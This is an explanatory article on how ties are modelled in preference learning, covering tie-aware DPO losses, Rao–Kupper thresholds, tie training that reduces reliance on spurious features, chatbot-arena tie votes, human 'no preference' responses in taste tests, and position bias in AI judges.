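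For the main experiments, Guo and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public collection of answer pairs scored by GPT-4, and found that 17% of the pairs have identical scores. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties, so more ties meant fewer clear pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten.

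| Share of ties in training | Mistral, plain DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, plain DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. But for Mistral, both methods' scores fell with every increase in the share of ties, and TODO's fell more overall (0.50 points, against 0.32). The best Mistral model was trained on no ties, so the tie penalty did not contribute to its score. For Llama 3, TODO scored highest with 20% ties, but the scores showed no clear trend.

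On six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, TODO had a higher average than plain DPO in all eight comparisons. Its lead was 0.2 to 0.6 points for Llama 3. For Mistral, the lead was largest, at 4.8 points, when the data contained no ties. Plain DPO's average for Mistral was 66.2 with no ties, 70.6 when a tenth of the pairs were ties, and 65.6 when three tenths were. These swings look more like unstable training than an effect of ties.

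Guo and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and can declare a tie. This experiment is their best evidence for the tie penalty because the labels come from people. When they raised the share of ties from zero to 17%, TODO's accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while plain DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. Those TODO figures match the runs with a threshold of 0.1; with the usual 0.5, ties raised its accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.9%. If the test had 1,500 pairs, as the UltraFeedback test did, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the gain is suggestive at best.

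### An offset demands more, a threshold allows for ties

On clear pairs, the penalty in both methods is −log σ(d − ε). That formula was already in use for a different purpose. Meta had added an offset m to the reward model's loss for Llama 2, so that each recorded win added

−log σ(d − m).

The offset depended on the judge's grade, to give the strongest preferences the largest reward differences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* lists one set of values that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". DPO with an offset, a method by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, applies the same idea to DPO and bases the offset on the scores of the two answers.

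An indifference threshold concerns the weakest preferences. In Meta's scheme, a pair that the judge finds nearly equal gets an offset of 0. This leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty, so training still pushes the two rewards apart. A recorded win never pulls them together, whatever the offset. Only a tie label can do that, or a set of thresholds between grades like the one in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, where a "slightly better" label also penalizes a very large difference in reward.

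Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their Rao–Kupper loss, restricted to clear pairs, is the same as DPO with a fixed offset. What they add is the tie term. The earlier example of 100 comparisons, in which A won 50, B won 20 and 30 were ties, shows how much this matters:

| Fit | Reward difference d |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ties dropped | 0.92 |
| Fixed offset of 1.10, ties dropped | 1.61 |
| Rao–Kupper with ε = 1.10, ties kept | 0.90 |

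The two lower rows use the same number, 1.10, and the same penalty for wins. The penalty inflates the estimated difference by three quarters when ties are left out, but brings it slightly below the Bradley–Terry value when they are included. A developer who uses the Rao–Kupper penalty for wins but leaves out the ties therefore comes closer to making the model exaggerate small differences than to making it indifferent to them.

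TODO's results without ties are, in effect, a test of a fixed offset. On MT-Bench, the offset of 0.5 raised Mistral's score by 0.28 points and Llama 3's by 0.05. In a separate comparison with other methods, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader and apparently an offset of 0.1. There, TODO without ties scored 5.85 and plain DPO scored 5.94. Together, these results make the benefit of a fixed offset doubtful. Variable offsets may not help much with large data sets either. Meta removed the variable offset from Llama 3's reward model after seeing diminishing gains as its data grew.

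Guo and colleagues suggest that allowing for uncertainty makes TODO more robust to noisy labels even when the data contain no ties. The gradient gives little reason to expect this, because an offset strengthens the push from every recorded win, including those where the judge picked the wrong answer. At d = −2, for example, an offset of 0.5 raises the push from 0.88 to 0.92, whether the model or the label is wrong.

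They also propose combining the two ideas by replacing the fixed ε in both penalties with the gap between the answers' scores. For clear pairs, this gives DPO with an offset. But when the scores are equal, the gap is zero, and a Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of zero gives ties no probability. The combined loss would still need a separate positive threshold for ties, either set by hand or estimated from judges who can answer "about equal".

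## Ties that teach a model what not to care about

A tie between two answers is evidence that the differences between them don't affect quality. If a long answer and a short one are equally good, the extra length was worth nothing. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses such pairs to make models rely less on spurious features such as length, flattery and tidy formatting, which often correlate with quality in the training data but don't make an answer better. The method, called tie training, leaves the DPO loss unchanged and needs no indifference threshold.

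### What correct labels leave out

The theory describes each answer by a list of features. Causal features determine how good the answer is, and spurious features do not. The reward is a weighted sum of all of them, and training changes only the weights. Moya and colleagues prove that DPO generally ends up with some weight on spurious features, even with unlimited data, if either of these conditions holds:

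- Winners have more (or less) of a spurious feature than losers, on average.
- Differences in spurious features correlate with differences in causal ones.

"Generally" here means except by exact coincidence: either the two effects cancel, or winners and losers have the same average amount of every spurious feature and the correlations add nothing. The theorem also assumes that no feature difference is an exact combination of the others, that people's preferences don't depend on the spurious features, and that reward differences stay well below 1. It also applies to separate reward models, which use the same penalty with β = 1 and starting weights of zero.

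When reward differences are small, the penalty for a recorded win is close to

−log σ(d) ≈ log 2 − d/2 + d²/8.

This curve is lowest at d = 2 for every pair, so training pushes every winner toward the same lead over its loser, however much better the winner is. The best change in the weights is (2/β)Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the average difference in features between winner and loser, and Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences.

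Suppose the winner is better in quality by 1 in half of the pairs and by 3 in the other half, and is always longer by 1. Weighting quality would give winners in the second half three times the lead of those in the first, while weighting length gives every winner the same lead. The approximation therefore puts all the weight on length, even though the judges picked the higher-quality option every time.

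The approximation is already inaccurate at a lead of 2, so the theory describes early training better than late training. With the exact penalty, the result is less extreme. If training continues long enough, a unit of length counts as much as a unit of quality.

The labels in this example are correct but don't show how much better each winner is. Judges who sometimes make mistakes would help, because they make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. If they ignore length and follow the Bradley–Terry model, they choose the better answer 73% of the time when the quality difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Only a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length reproduces both percentages. With unlimited data from such judges, the exact penalty therefore leaves no weight on length.

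This is an important exception to the theorem, because most preference learning assumes exactly such judges. A simulation in the paper fits this reading. When its Bradley–Terry judges responded only to causal features, the weight on spurious features rose early in training and then drifted down, although it was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own summary, states that these methods make a model sensitive to every feature that correlates with true value. That is too strong as a general rule but reasonable to expect with real data, because judges rarely err in exactly the proportions this exception requires.

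Weight on a spurious feature does no harm while the feature stays correlated with quality. Suppose better answers tended to be longer in the training data. If that stops being true after training, length adds noise to the model's rewards, and if better answers become shorter, it favours the wrong answers. Moya and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. One comes from the limited number of training pairs and shrinks as that number grows. The other comes from the change in the correlations, and more pairs from the same source don't reduce it.

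### How a tie removes weight

Tie training has two steps. Developers collect pairs of answers with equal true value, then add them to the training data with balanced labels. They can pick each winner at random, or add every pair twice so that each answer wins once. With both labels, the average penalty for a tied pair is the one that Christiano and colleagues used when they counted a tie as half a win for each clip:

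−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when the reward difference d is 0. Its slope, ½ tanh(d/2), always has the same sign as d, so training pulls the two rewards together.

RRM, a method for training robust reward models that Liu, Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, had already given soft labels to neutral pairs. Tie training's new contribution is an analysis of how ties change the weights. Two equally good answers have the same causal features, so the weight on quality contributes nothing to the reward difference d. Training can reduce d only by lowering the weights on the other features that differ between the answers.

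If a quarter of the training pairs in the earlier example are ties that differ only by one unit of length, the same approximation gives a weight on length of 0.75, down from 2, and a weight on quality of 0.5, up from 0. If half of the pairs are ties, the weights are 0.33 on length and 0.67 on quality. With the exact penalty, length eventually loses all its weight. The ties add no information about quality, but its weight rises because the model still has to fit the wins and can rely less on length to do so.

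Moya and colleagues also prove a general limit for cases in which every spurious feature varies equally. If a share t of the training pairs are ties, and spurious features vary R times as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs (measured by variance), the weight on them falls to at most

(1 − t)/(1 − t + tR)

of its former size. With R = 5, this is 64% when a tenth of the pairs are ties, 38% when a quarter are, and 17% when half are. In simulations with linear rewards, the measured reductions followed this formula closely. The weights on causal features also moved about 80% of the way towards the values they would have had with no spurious features in the data, so the ties did more than shrink every weight.

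The proof assumes a stability condition, which is that adding ties does not strengthen the combined push from the ordinary pairs towards spurious features. With several such features, the theorem limits only their joint effect, so the weight on any one of them may still rise.

### Balanced labels are a zero threshold

The Rao–Kupper penalty for a tie is −log σ(d − ε) − log σ(−d − ε), plus a constant that doesn't affect training.

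As ε approaches zero, this becomes twice the balanced penalty. Apart from that factor of two, training with balanced labels is therefore the same as training with the Rao–Kupper tie penalty at a threshold of zero.

A positive threshold weakens the pull. For small reward differences, it multiplies the pull by 4ν/(1 + ν)², where ν = e^ε. This is three quarters at ε = log 3, the value Chen and colleagues used for DPO with an explicit tie probability. For large differences, the threshold hardly matters. The table gives the strength of the pull towards zero when each tied pair appears with both labels:

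| Reward difference d | ε = 0 (balanced labels) | ε = log 3 | ε = log 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The right threshold depends on where the tie came from. If a developer creates a pair by removing the emojis from an answer, the reward difference should be zero, and there is no reason to weaken the pull toward equal rewards. If a judge failed to notice a difference, a positive threshold describes the tie better and makes it easier for other training pairs to keep the two rewards slightly apart.

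### A network that follows a shortcut

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a small neural network whose features they controlled. Each item had a hidden quality and ten causal features that measured it with errors as large as the variation in quality. Ten spurious features and one extra shortcut also correlated with quality in the training data. A fixed random network then mixed all these features, so the reward model's inputs didn't separate the causal ones from the others. In the main test, the researchers reversed the spurious correlations.

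Without ties, accuracy on this test stayed near 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the pairs, accuracy reached about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs in total. Adding ties didn't reduce accuracy on data like the training data. With small training sets, ties made little visible difference.

The failure without ties is unsurprising, because the shortcut measured quality with much less error than the causal features did. A network trained to predict the labels should use the shortcut, and more data could only reinforce that. This setup is probably closer to practice than the theorem's assumption of linear rewards, because a model can easily detect an answer's length but may have difficulty detecting whether it is accurate.

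The ties, however, were unusually good. According to the paper's list of settings, each tie compared an item with a copy that had the same causal features but opposite values of the spurious features and the shortcut, exactly the features that the test later reversed.

### Hotels with impressive lobbies

In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, read descriptions of two invented hotels and recommended one. Price, distance from the user's destination, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also included seven facts that did not affect quality but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in training: street number, floor, building age, year of renovation, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees.

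Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with ties added to make up 30% of the combined data. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality and was labeled at random. In informative ties, one hotel had the most impressive values on the seven irrelevant facts and the other had the least impressive. In uninformative ties, those facts still varied with quality, so the two hotels looked much alike. Each test had 2,000 pairs.

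| Training data | Correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties barely reduced performance on familiar data, and even the uninformative ones helped considerably. Informative and uninformative ties differed clearly only when the correlations were reversed.

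The model trained with informative ties did better when the correlations were reversed (87%) than when there were none (83%). A small remaining weight on the irrelevant facts would explain this. When those facts run exactly opposite to quality, a small weight on them reduces the better hotel's lead without erasing it, but when they are random, they sometimes outweigh a small difference in quality. So tie training reduced the model's reliance on the irrelevant facts but probably didn't eliminate it, and the 83% is the better guide to how much remains.

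A small share of ties produced much of the gain. In a separate set of runs, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from 64% without ties to about 75% when a tenth of the data were ties, and to 86% when half were. Results also varied less between runs as the share of ties grew. Another variant mixed informative and uninformative ties. When only a tenth of the ties were informative, accuracy under reversed correlations was 82%, about halfway between the results when none were and when all were.

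### Choosing the ties that teach most

Some ties teach a model nothing. If a model already gives equal rewards to two equally good hotels, one with a large lobby and one with a small one, the two balanced labels push with equal strength in opposite directions, so training on the pair changes nothing on average. The same tie would be useful for a model that prefers large lobbies. In *Selective Tie Learning*, an October follow-up, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this difference to pick a small number of ties from a large pool.

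The method first trains a model on ordinary pairs alone, then predicts how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. Reliance is the average squared contribution of those features to the reward difference. A tie's influence is the predicted drop in reliance when the tie is added to training with a small weight in the loss. It depends on how strongly the tie pushes the model's weights and on the direction in which they change once the model's other weights have readjusted to fit the ordinary pairs. Some ties have a negative influence, so adding them would increase reliance.

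As long as the ties' total weight is small, their influences add up, so the best set of a given size consists of the ties with the highest scores. As the weight grows, the effects of similar ties start to overlap, because training on one leaves less to learn from another.

Calculating influence exactly requires knowing which features are spurious. A simpler rule ranks ties by the absolute reward difference that the first model assigns them. If the spurious differences in the pool are normally distributed and follow the same pattern as in the training data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to d × tanh(d/2), where d is that reward difference. A tie with a difference of 2 then has about three times the expected influence of one with a difference of 1, and about twelve times that of one with a difference of 0.5.

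By this measure, Chen and colleagues picked the least useful ties for their summarisation experiment, because they chose the pairs to which a trained DPO model gave the smallest reward differences. They wanted to label real ties correctly, and a small reward difference is a sensible guide to that. But when the difference is already small, training on the pair as a tie corrects little.

In simulations with linear rewards, the predicted influence of a single tie was off by about 4% and had the right sign in 99.8% of cases. Ranking ties by reward difference worked almost as well as ranking them by exact influence. A set of 100 ties chosen by reward difference matched the accuracy of about 300 random ones. In a neural network, 500 selected ties did better than 1,500 random ones.

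Two tests used the same small Llama model. One was a version of the hotel task. In the other, the model chose between a safe and an unsafe answer, and the safe one usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Each tie compared a safe answer with a copy from which the researchers had removed the emojis. Accuracy with reversed correlations was:

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest reward differences |
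|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties beat 750 random ones. The advantage disappears as the selection approaches the whole pool, because both methods then use the same ties. For emojis, the low-compute ranking even did better than an estimate of influence, which requires rough approximations for a language model. Selection reduces only the training on ties, and developers must still build the pool, train a first model to score it, and then train again.

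### Near-ties, extra data and better pairs

Exact equality is hard to guarantee, so tie training must work on near-ties to be of much use. When two answers differ slightly in quality, random labels also reduce the weight on quality. If quality varies a tenth as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, and half of the pairs are ties, the formula for linear rewards implies that this weight falls by about 9%, ignoring any correlation between features. If quality varies just as much in the ties, the weight falls by half. In the linear simulations of Moya and colleagues, near-ties still removed most of the spurious weight when spurious features varied far more than causal ones. The hotel ties were also near-ties.

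Extra training data could explain some of the gains on the hotel task. The researchers counter that the neural network didn't improve when they added ordinary pairs, and that informative ties did better than the same number of uninformative ones. The second finding is stronger evidence because it comes from the hotel task itself. But the paper doesn't report a hotel run with more ordinary pairs in place of the ties, so we can't tell how much of the improvement from 64% to 77% came from extra training.

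*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* gives two reasons not to break ties by looking more closely and training on whichever answer is slightly better. First, the slight winners would still tend to have more of the spurious feature, whereas balanced labels remove that correlation by design. Second, when two answers are nearly equal, the extra effort can teach the model little about quality, and a judge who is even slightly swayed by length will mostly pick the longer one. Training on those choices increases the weight on length.

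Developers could also build pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one. When length contributes 0.5 to the reward difference and quality contributes very little, such a pair pushes against length with a strength of 0.62, compared with 0.24 for a tie with both labels. When length contributes 3, the strengths are 0.95 and 0.91, although the tie takes up two places in the training data. According to the post, developers can build such pairs only for features they can name, and too many pairs favoring shorter answers would teach the model to dislike length. Ties stop pulling once a feature's weight reaches zero, and they work on any feature that differs between equally good answers, including those nobody has thought of.

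### When the tied answers were not equal

Balanced labels reduce the weight on everything that separates the tied answers, including things that matter. Suppose two programs look equally good to a judge, but one has a security flaw, and other training pairs have taught the model a reward difference of 1 between secure and insecure code. If a developer adds this pair with each program labelled as better once, training pulls that difference towards zero with a strength of 0.46. A threshold of log 3 would lower the pull only to 0.37. Discarding the pair, as many developers do with ties, would leave the difference unchanged.

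The danger is greatest if judges consistently miss the same thing. A reader's comment on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes judges who can see only whether an answer looks good. That impression might correlate with real quality at 0.8 after a quick look and 0.95 after a careful one. The researchers agree that tie training can't take a model beyond the most careful judgement available. It can, however, use ties from careful judges to reduce the weight the model puts on whatever impresses hurried ones.

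Biased judges pass on their bias through ties as well as wins. If a judge rates a polished answer with one error equal to a plain answer with none, training moves the model towards a reward in which polish offsets the error. The researchers describe tie training as a remedy for models that learn the wrong lesson from good judgements, not as a remedy for bad judgements.

In every experiment, the researchers controlled whether the tied items were equal, so the results don't show how much harm mistaken ties would do. For real training, the post suggests that companies could get ties by keeping the pairs their judges already mark as about equal. They could also ask a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and have people or other models check the result.

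Selecting ties by reward difference makes those checks more important. A large difference on a supposed tie may mean that the model relies on a spurious feature, or that it has picked up a real difference the judge missed. If some ties are mislabeled, the ranking would tend to put the worst mistakes at the top. *Selective Tie Learning* tested only ties built to preserve quality, so this problem could hardly arise there. When ties come from human judges, developers should have the highest-ranked pairs rechecked before training on them.

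## What people mean when they vote for a tie

Tie training assumes that tied answers are equally good, and the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models assume that ties become more common as two rewards get closer. Votes from public chatbot comparisons are one way to check these assumptions. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, renamed Arena in January 2026), a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the first, the second, "tie" or "both bad".

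### Ties and model ratings

Arenas turn these votes into one rating per model, and a tie moves the two ratings closer together. Under Elo, the chess rating system, a model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64, and a tie counts as 0.5. The tie therefore lowers the higher-rated model's rating by 0.14 times K, the constant that sets the size of each update, and raises the other model's rating by the same amount.

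Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether ties should be treated this way. They replayed three collections of real votes in chronological order: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each were ties, probably including "both bad" votes. Four rating systems predicted each vote before updating on it, choosing a tie when the two models' chances of winning were close enough. Tang and colleagues then reran the systems without updating the ratings after ties, but still scored the predictions on every vote.

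| Rating system | Correct on search votes, ties used | Correct on search votes, ties ignored | Average relative gain, all three collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9% | 45.0% | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 46.3% | 47.3% | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0% | 47.9% | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.9% | 46.9% | 0.5% |

Skipping the same number of updates at random changed almost nothing, so the gain doesn't come from simply using less data. But the gain is at most a point or two for most systems, and they are still wrong more than half the time.

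The experiment is also mainly a test of counting a tie as half a win for each side. TrueSkill, the only one of the four with a threshold built into its updates, gained least from ignoring ties, as we would expect if the half-wins were the problem. But Glicko-2, which has no threshold, gained only slightly more. Tang and colleagues didn't test a fitted Rao–Kupper or Davidson model.

The researchers suspected that ties depend more on the prompt than on the models. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Most other ratings made no significant difference. If ties normally make up 35% of votes, a factor of 1.37 would raise them to 48% on the easiest prompts, so users would still pick a winner about half the time.

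Ties were almost unrelated to the gap between the two models' ratings. They became slightly rarer only for the widest tenth of gaps, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that ties don't indicate equal ability.

The nearly flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard tie models predict one too. The higher-rated model won about 61% of the text battles that didn't end in a tie. Suppose equally rated models tie 35% of the time. When the favourite wins 61% of decided battles, both Rao–Kupper and Davidson predict that ties fall only to 34%. When the favourite wins 75%, Davidson predicts 32% and Rao–Kupper 30%, which are risk ratios of 0.91 and 0.86 relative to equally rated models. Rating gaps this small would not change the share of ties much, whatever voters mean by a tie.

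### Models can differ when their answers don't

A rating system gives each model one number, but preference learning gives a reward to each answer. Two chatbots asked for the capital of France will both say Paris, even if one is far better overall. Their answers then have nearly equal rewards, so a threshold on the reward difference predicts a tie. The link between ties and easy prompts is therefore a reason not to move the two models' ratings closer after a tie, but it fits well with the idea that a tie means a small difference between the answers.

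Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* by comparing what the answers contained. They analysed 5,103 single-question battles from Search Arena, the version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. GPT-4.1 listed the facts a good response should contain, about 12.5 per battle, and checked which of them each answer included. The answer that users voted for tended to score higher on these facts. When users voted for a tie, the distribution of score differences peaked near zero.

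Individual ties were much harder to recognise. The researchers counted two answers as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.07. They chose this value because it split the users' ties about equally into wins for the first answer, wins for the second and ties, so about two thirds of the users' ties had a larger gap. The score counts only facts, so clarity, tone or something else it doesn't measure may have balanced some of those larger gaps.

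### Winners where there is little to choose

People often pick a winner even when two answers are nearly identical. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 135,634 LMArena votes from April to July 2025, of which 27.5% were "tie" or "both bad". More than 1,000 prompts consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and users picked a winner for 79% of them. Greetings therefore produced fewer ties than the average prompt, even though they are about as easy as a prompt can be. This is in some tension with the results of Tang and colleagues.

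Jung and colleagues suggest that these choices were arbitrary and add noise to the rankings. Some users may also have liked one greeting better. Showing the same pair again with the sides swapped would help separate the two explanations, but the votes don't include such repeats.

The maths prompts are more informative because they have correct answers. Two AI models checked the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 pairs on which both checkers agreed. Both answers were correct in 67% of the pairs, yet users named a winner in 56% of those. When only one answer was correct, they chose it 74% of the time. Among correct answers, 50% of the winners were concise and 48% were elaborate. Users may well have been voting on the style of the explanation, and if so, their preferences differed.

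Sensory scientists study the same behaviour with food, where they can make the two options identical. They give people two samples of the same product, ask which one they prefer and offer a "no preference" option. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments with over 2,000 consumers. When comparing identical potato chips, about 30% answered "no preference" and the other 70% stated a preference. Earlier work had reported that 40% preferred each sample and 20% had no preference, but this split did not always appear in the 2003 experiments.

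Offering two or three versions of the "no preference" option raised its share of the answers to as much as 60%, but moving the option to a different place on the sheet made no significant difference. Culture matters too. When Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave identical grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese, only 24% of the Americans' answers and 9% of the Japanese answers were "no preference".

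The samples are identical, so d is zero and the share of ties t gives the Rao–Kupper threshold directly: ε = log[(1 + t)/(1 − t)].

| Identical samples | "No preference" | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, one "no preference" option | about 30% | 0.62 |
| Chips, several such options | up to about 60% | 1.39 |
| Grapefruit juice, Americans | 24% | 0.49 |
| Grapefruit juice, Japanese | 9% | 0.18 |

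The implied threshold must partly measure how willing people are to say they have no preference, since extra boxes on an answer sheet are unlikely to more than double the smallest difference people can taste.

A few of the stated preferences could be genuine, since two chips from one bag are never quite the same. But *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the test itself encourages people to state a preference. Experimenters sometimes use identical pairs to screen for consumers who respond only to the product, and usually about 20–35% of the sample passes. With unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the pressure to state a preference, 80–90% passed.

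*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee et al., 2008) also found that most consumers reported false preferences in tests with chips, orange juice and cookies. False preferences were somewhat less common when people rated each sample separately, and least common with a six-point scale. The paper attributes this to the small number of categories, which makes equal ratings more likely, rather than to a change in how people judged.

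Sensory scientists use responses to pairs of identical samples to interpret other results. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, discuss the "identicality norm", the share of people expected to state a preference between identical samples of a given type of product. If an old and a new recipe receive equally many votes, but more people state a preference than the norm, the recipes probably aren't interchangeable. The votes of two groups with opposite tastes may be cancelling out. Christensen and colleagues warn that one earlier test of this kind gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

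Arenas could use the same idea, but users would notice if the two texts were identical. Arenas could instead show two answers with the same content and slightly different wording, which would show how often users pick a winner when the answers barely differ.

### AI judges call ties when the prompt lets them

AI models now provide many of the votes, and their ties depend on the instructions even more than people's do. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the same Search Arena battles. It called a tie in only 4.25% of them, while users voted "tie" in 20.5% and "both bad" in another 11.4%. Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which reserved ties for answers that cite the same sources and contain nearly identical information, and had no "both bad" option. When users picked a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the same one about 66% of the time.

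Other instructions produce the opposite result. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compares three prompting schemes on five open models, with 1,000 items each. The models called ties on 71–84% of the items under one scheme, on 82–94% under another, and on none under the third, which required a winner.

Scoring answers separately also creates ties. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gave equal scores to about 67% of pairs, but almost always picked a winner when it compared the two answers directly. The direct comparisons recovered useful information, so many of those ties came from a coarse scale, much like the equal ratings on Kim and colleagues' six-point scale.

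Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) suggest that when an AI judge must choose between two summaries and finds little difference in quality, position decides the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, they showed four judges pairs of news summaries of similar length, each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed 24–53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

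An "Equal" option, combined with instructions to reflect on each criterion separately, reduced disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44–65%. Pairs that a judge called equal in only one order still counted as disagreements, so the judges weren't just replacing one inconsistency with another. The study measured consistency but didn't test whether people would have called the same pairs equal.

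Developers often get ties from an AI judge by showing it the two answers in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as a tie. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), some of these ties consisted of votes that all went to the first answer shown, or all to the second, and instructions that shifted a judge's preference for a position also shifted the number of such ties. These ties may mean that the judge had no firm view, but a strong position bias can produce them even when one answer is moderately better.

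*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) interprets an AI judge's tie according to the pair being judged. A tie is correct if the two answers have the same substance and differ only in how they display citations. It may show good calibration if the pair is borderline, but if the answers differ moderately in quality, it means the judge has lost information.

### Four reasons to vote for a tie

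A person who votes for a tie may mean at least four things.

A judge may vote for a tie because they can't see a difference. Rao and Kupper had ties of this kind in mind, and a more careful or more expert judge would break some of them.

A judge may vote for a tie because the difference they see doesn't matter, and looking more closely wouldn't change that vote. For example, one answer uses bullet points and the other uses paragraphs, and the user is equally happy with either.

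A judge may vote for a tie because they find the answers incomparable. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues describe a user who entered only the word "Potatoes". One model wrote about history and nutrition, and the other wrote about varieties and cooking. The user preferred the second answer, presumably because they knew what they wanted, but an outside judge would have no obvious way to weigh a good history against good cooking advice. Economists meet the same problem in surveys, and *Incomplete Preferences in Choice Experiments* (Kataria and Shogren, 2010) treats it as an avoidable source of noise and bias.

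Finally, a judge may vote for a tie because both answers are bad. Such a vote reflects the quality of the answers rather than the difference between them. For example, an answer with one serious error and a completely nonsensical answer can both be useless to the person who asked.

### Improving one answer slightly

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether a tie means exact equality. Suppose a judge ties answer A, on the history of potatoes, with answer B, on cooking them. Adding an interesting fact to A gives A+, which the judge prefers to A. If A and B were exactly equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. So if the judge still can't choose between A+ and B, the original tie didn't mean exact equality.

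A threshold can make B tie with both A and an improved version, A+, even when A and B are comparable. Suppose ε is 1 and the rewards are 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.3 for A+. B ties with A and A+ because the gaps are only 0.8 and 0.5, but A+ beats A because the gap is 1.3. Luce's coffee cups illustrate the same intransitive indifference. A "both bad" vote can also stay the same after a small improvement, since a slightly better bad answer is usually still bad.

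If a second improvement, A++, is better than A+ by another 1.3, its reward is 2.6, which is 1.8 more than B's.

| Why A and B tied | A+ against A | A+ against B | A++ against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | A+ is better | A+ is better | A++ is better |
| Difference within a threshold of 1 | A+ is better | tie | A++ is better |
| Incomparable | A+ is better | tie | may still be a tie |

The conditions of Scott and Suppes imply that, with one fixed threshold ε and no noise, two noticeable improvements in a row to one answer must break a tie. If the judge ties B with A, A+ and A++, a single ε can't explain the votes. The judge might find A and B incomparable, or the threshold might be larger for answers on different subjects than for two versions of the same answer. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

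Real judges are noisy, so this test would need many votes on each pair. Arena data can't supply them, because users vote on whatever two models write, not on successive improvements to one answer.

### One threshold for every tie

Estimating ε from tie labels is straightforward if every tie means that the judge couldn't see a difference. Even then, judges may need separate thresholds. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. The annotators seem to have shared a view of which answers were better but differed in how large a gap they needed to name a winner. A model could represent this with a shared reward function and a separate ε for each judge.

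When people vote for a tie because the difference doesn't matter, the threshold ε should be near zero, as in tie training. Mixing these votes with ties from people who failed to perceive a difference gives an ε that is too large for the first kind of tie and too small for the second.

"Both bad" votes should stay out of the estimate. In Search Arena they make up 36% of all votes without a winner. In the running example, A wins 50 comparisons, B wins 20 and 30 are ties. If 11 of those ties were really "both bad", removing them lowers the Rao–Kupper threshold from 0.69 to 0.49 and raises the reward difference from 0.69 to 0.74. The discarded votes are still useful for other purposes, such as finding prompts on which both models fail, but a reward model that learns only from differences cannot use them.

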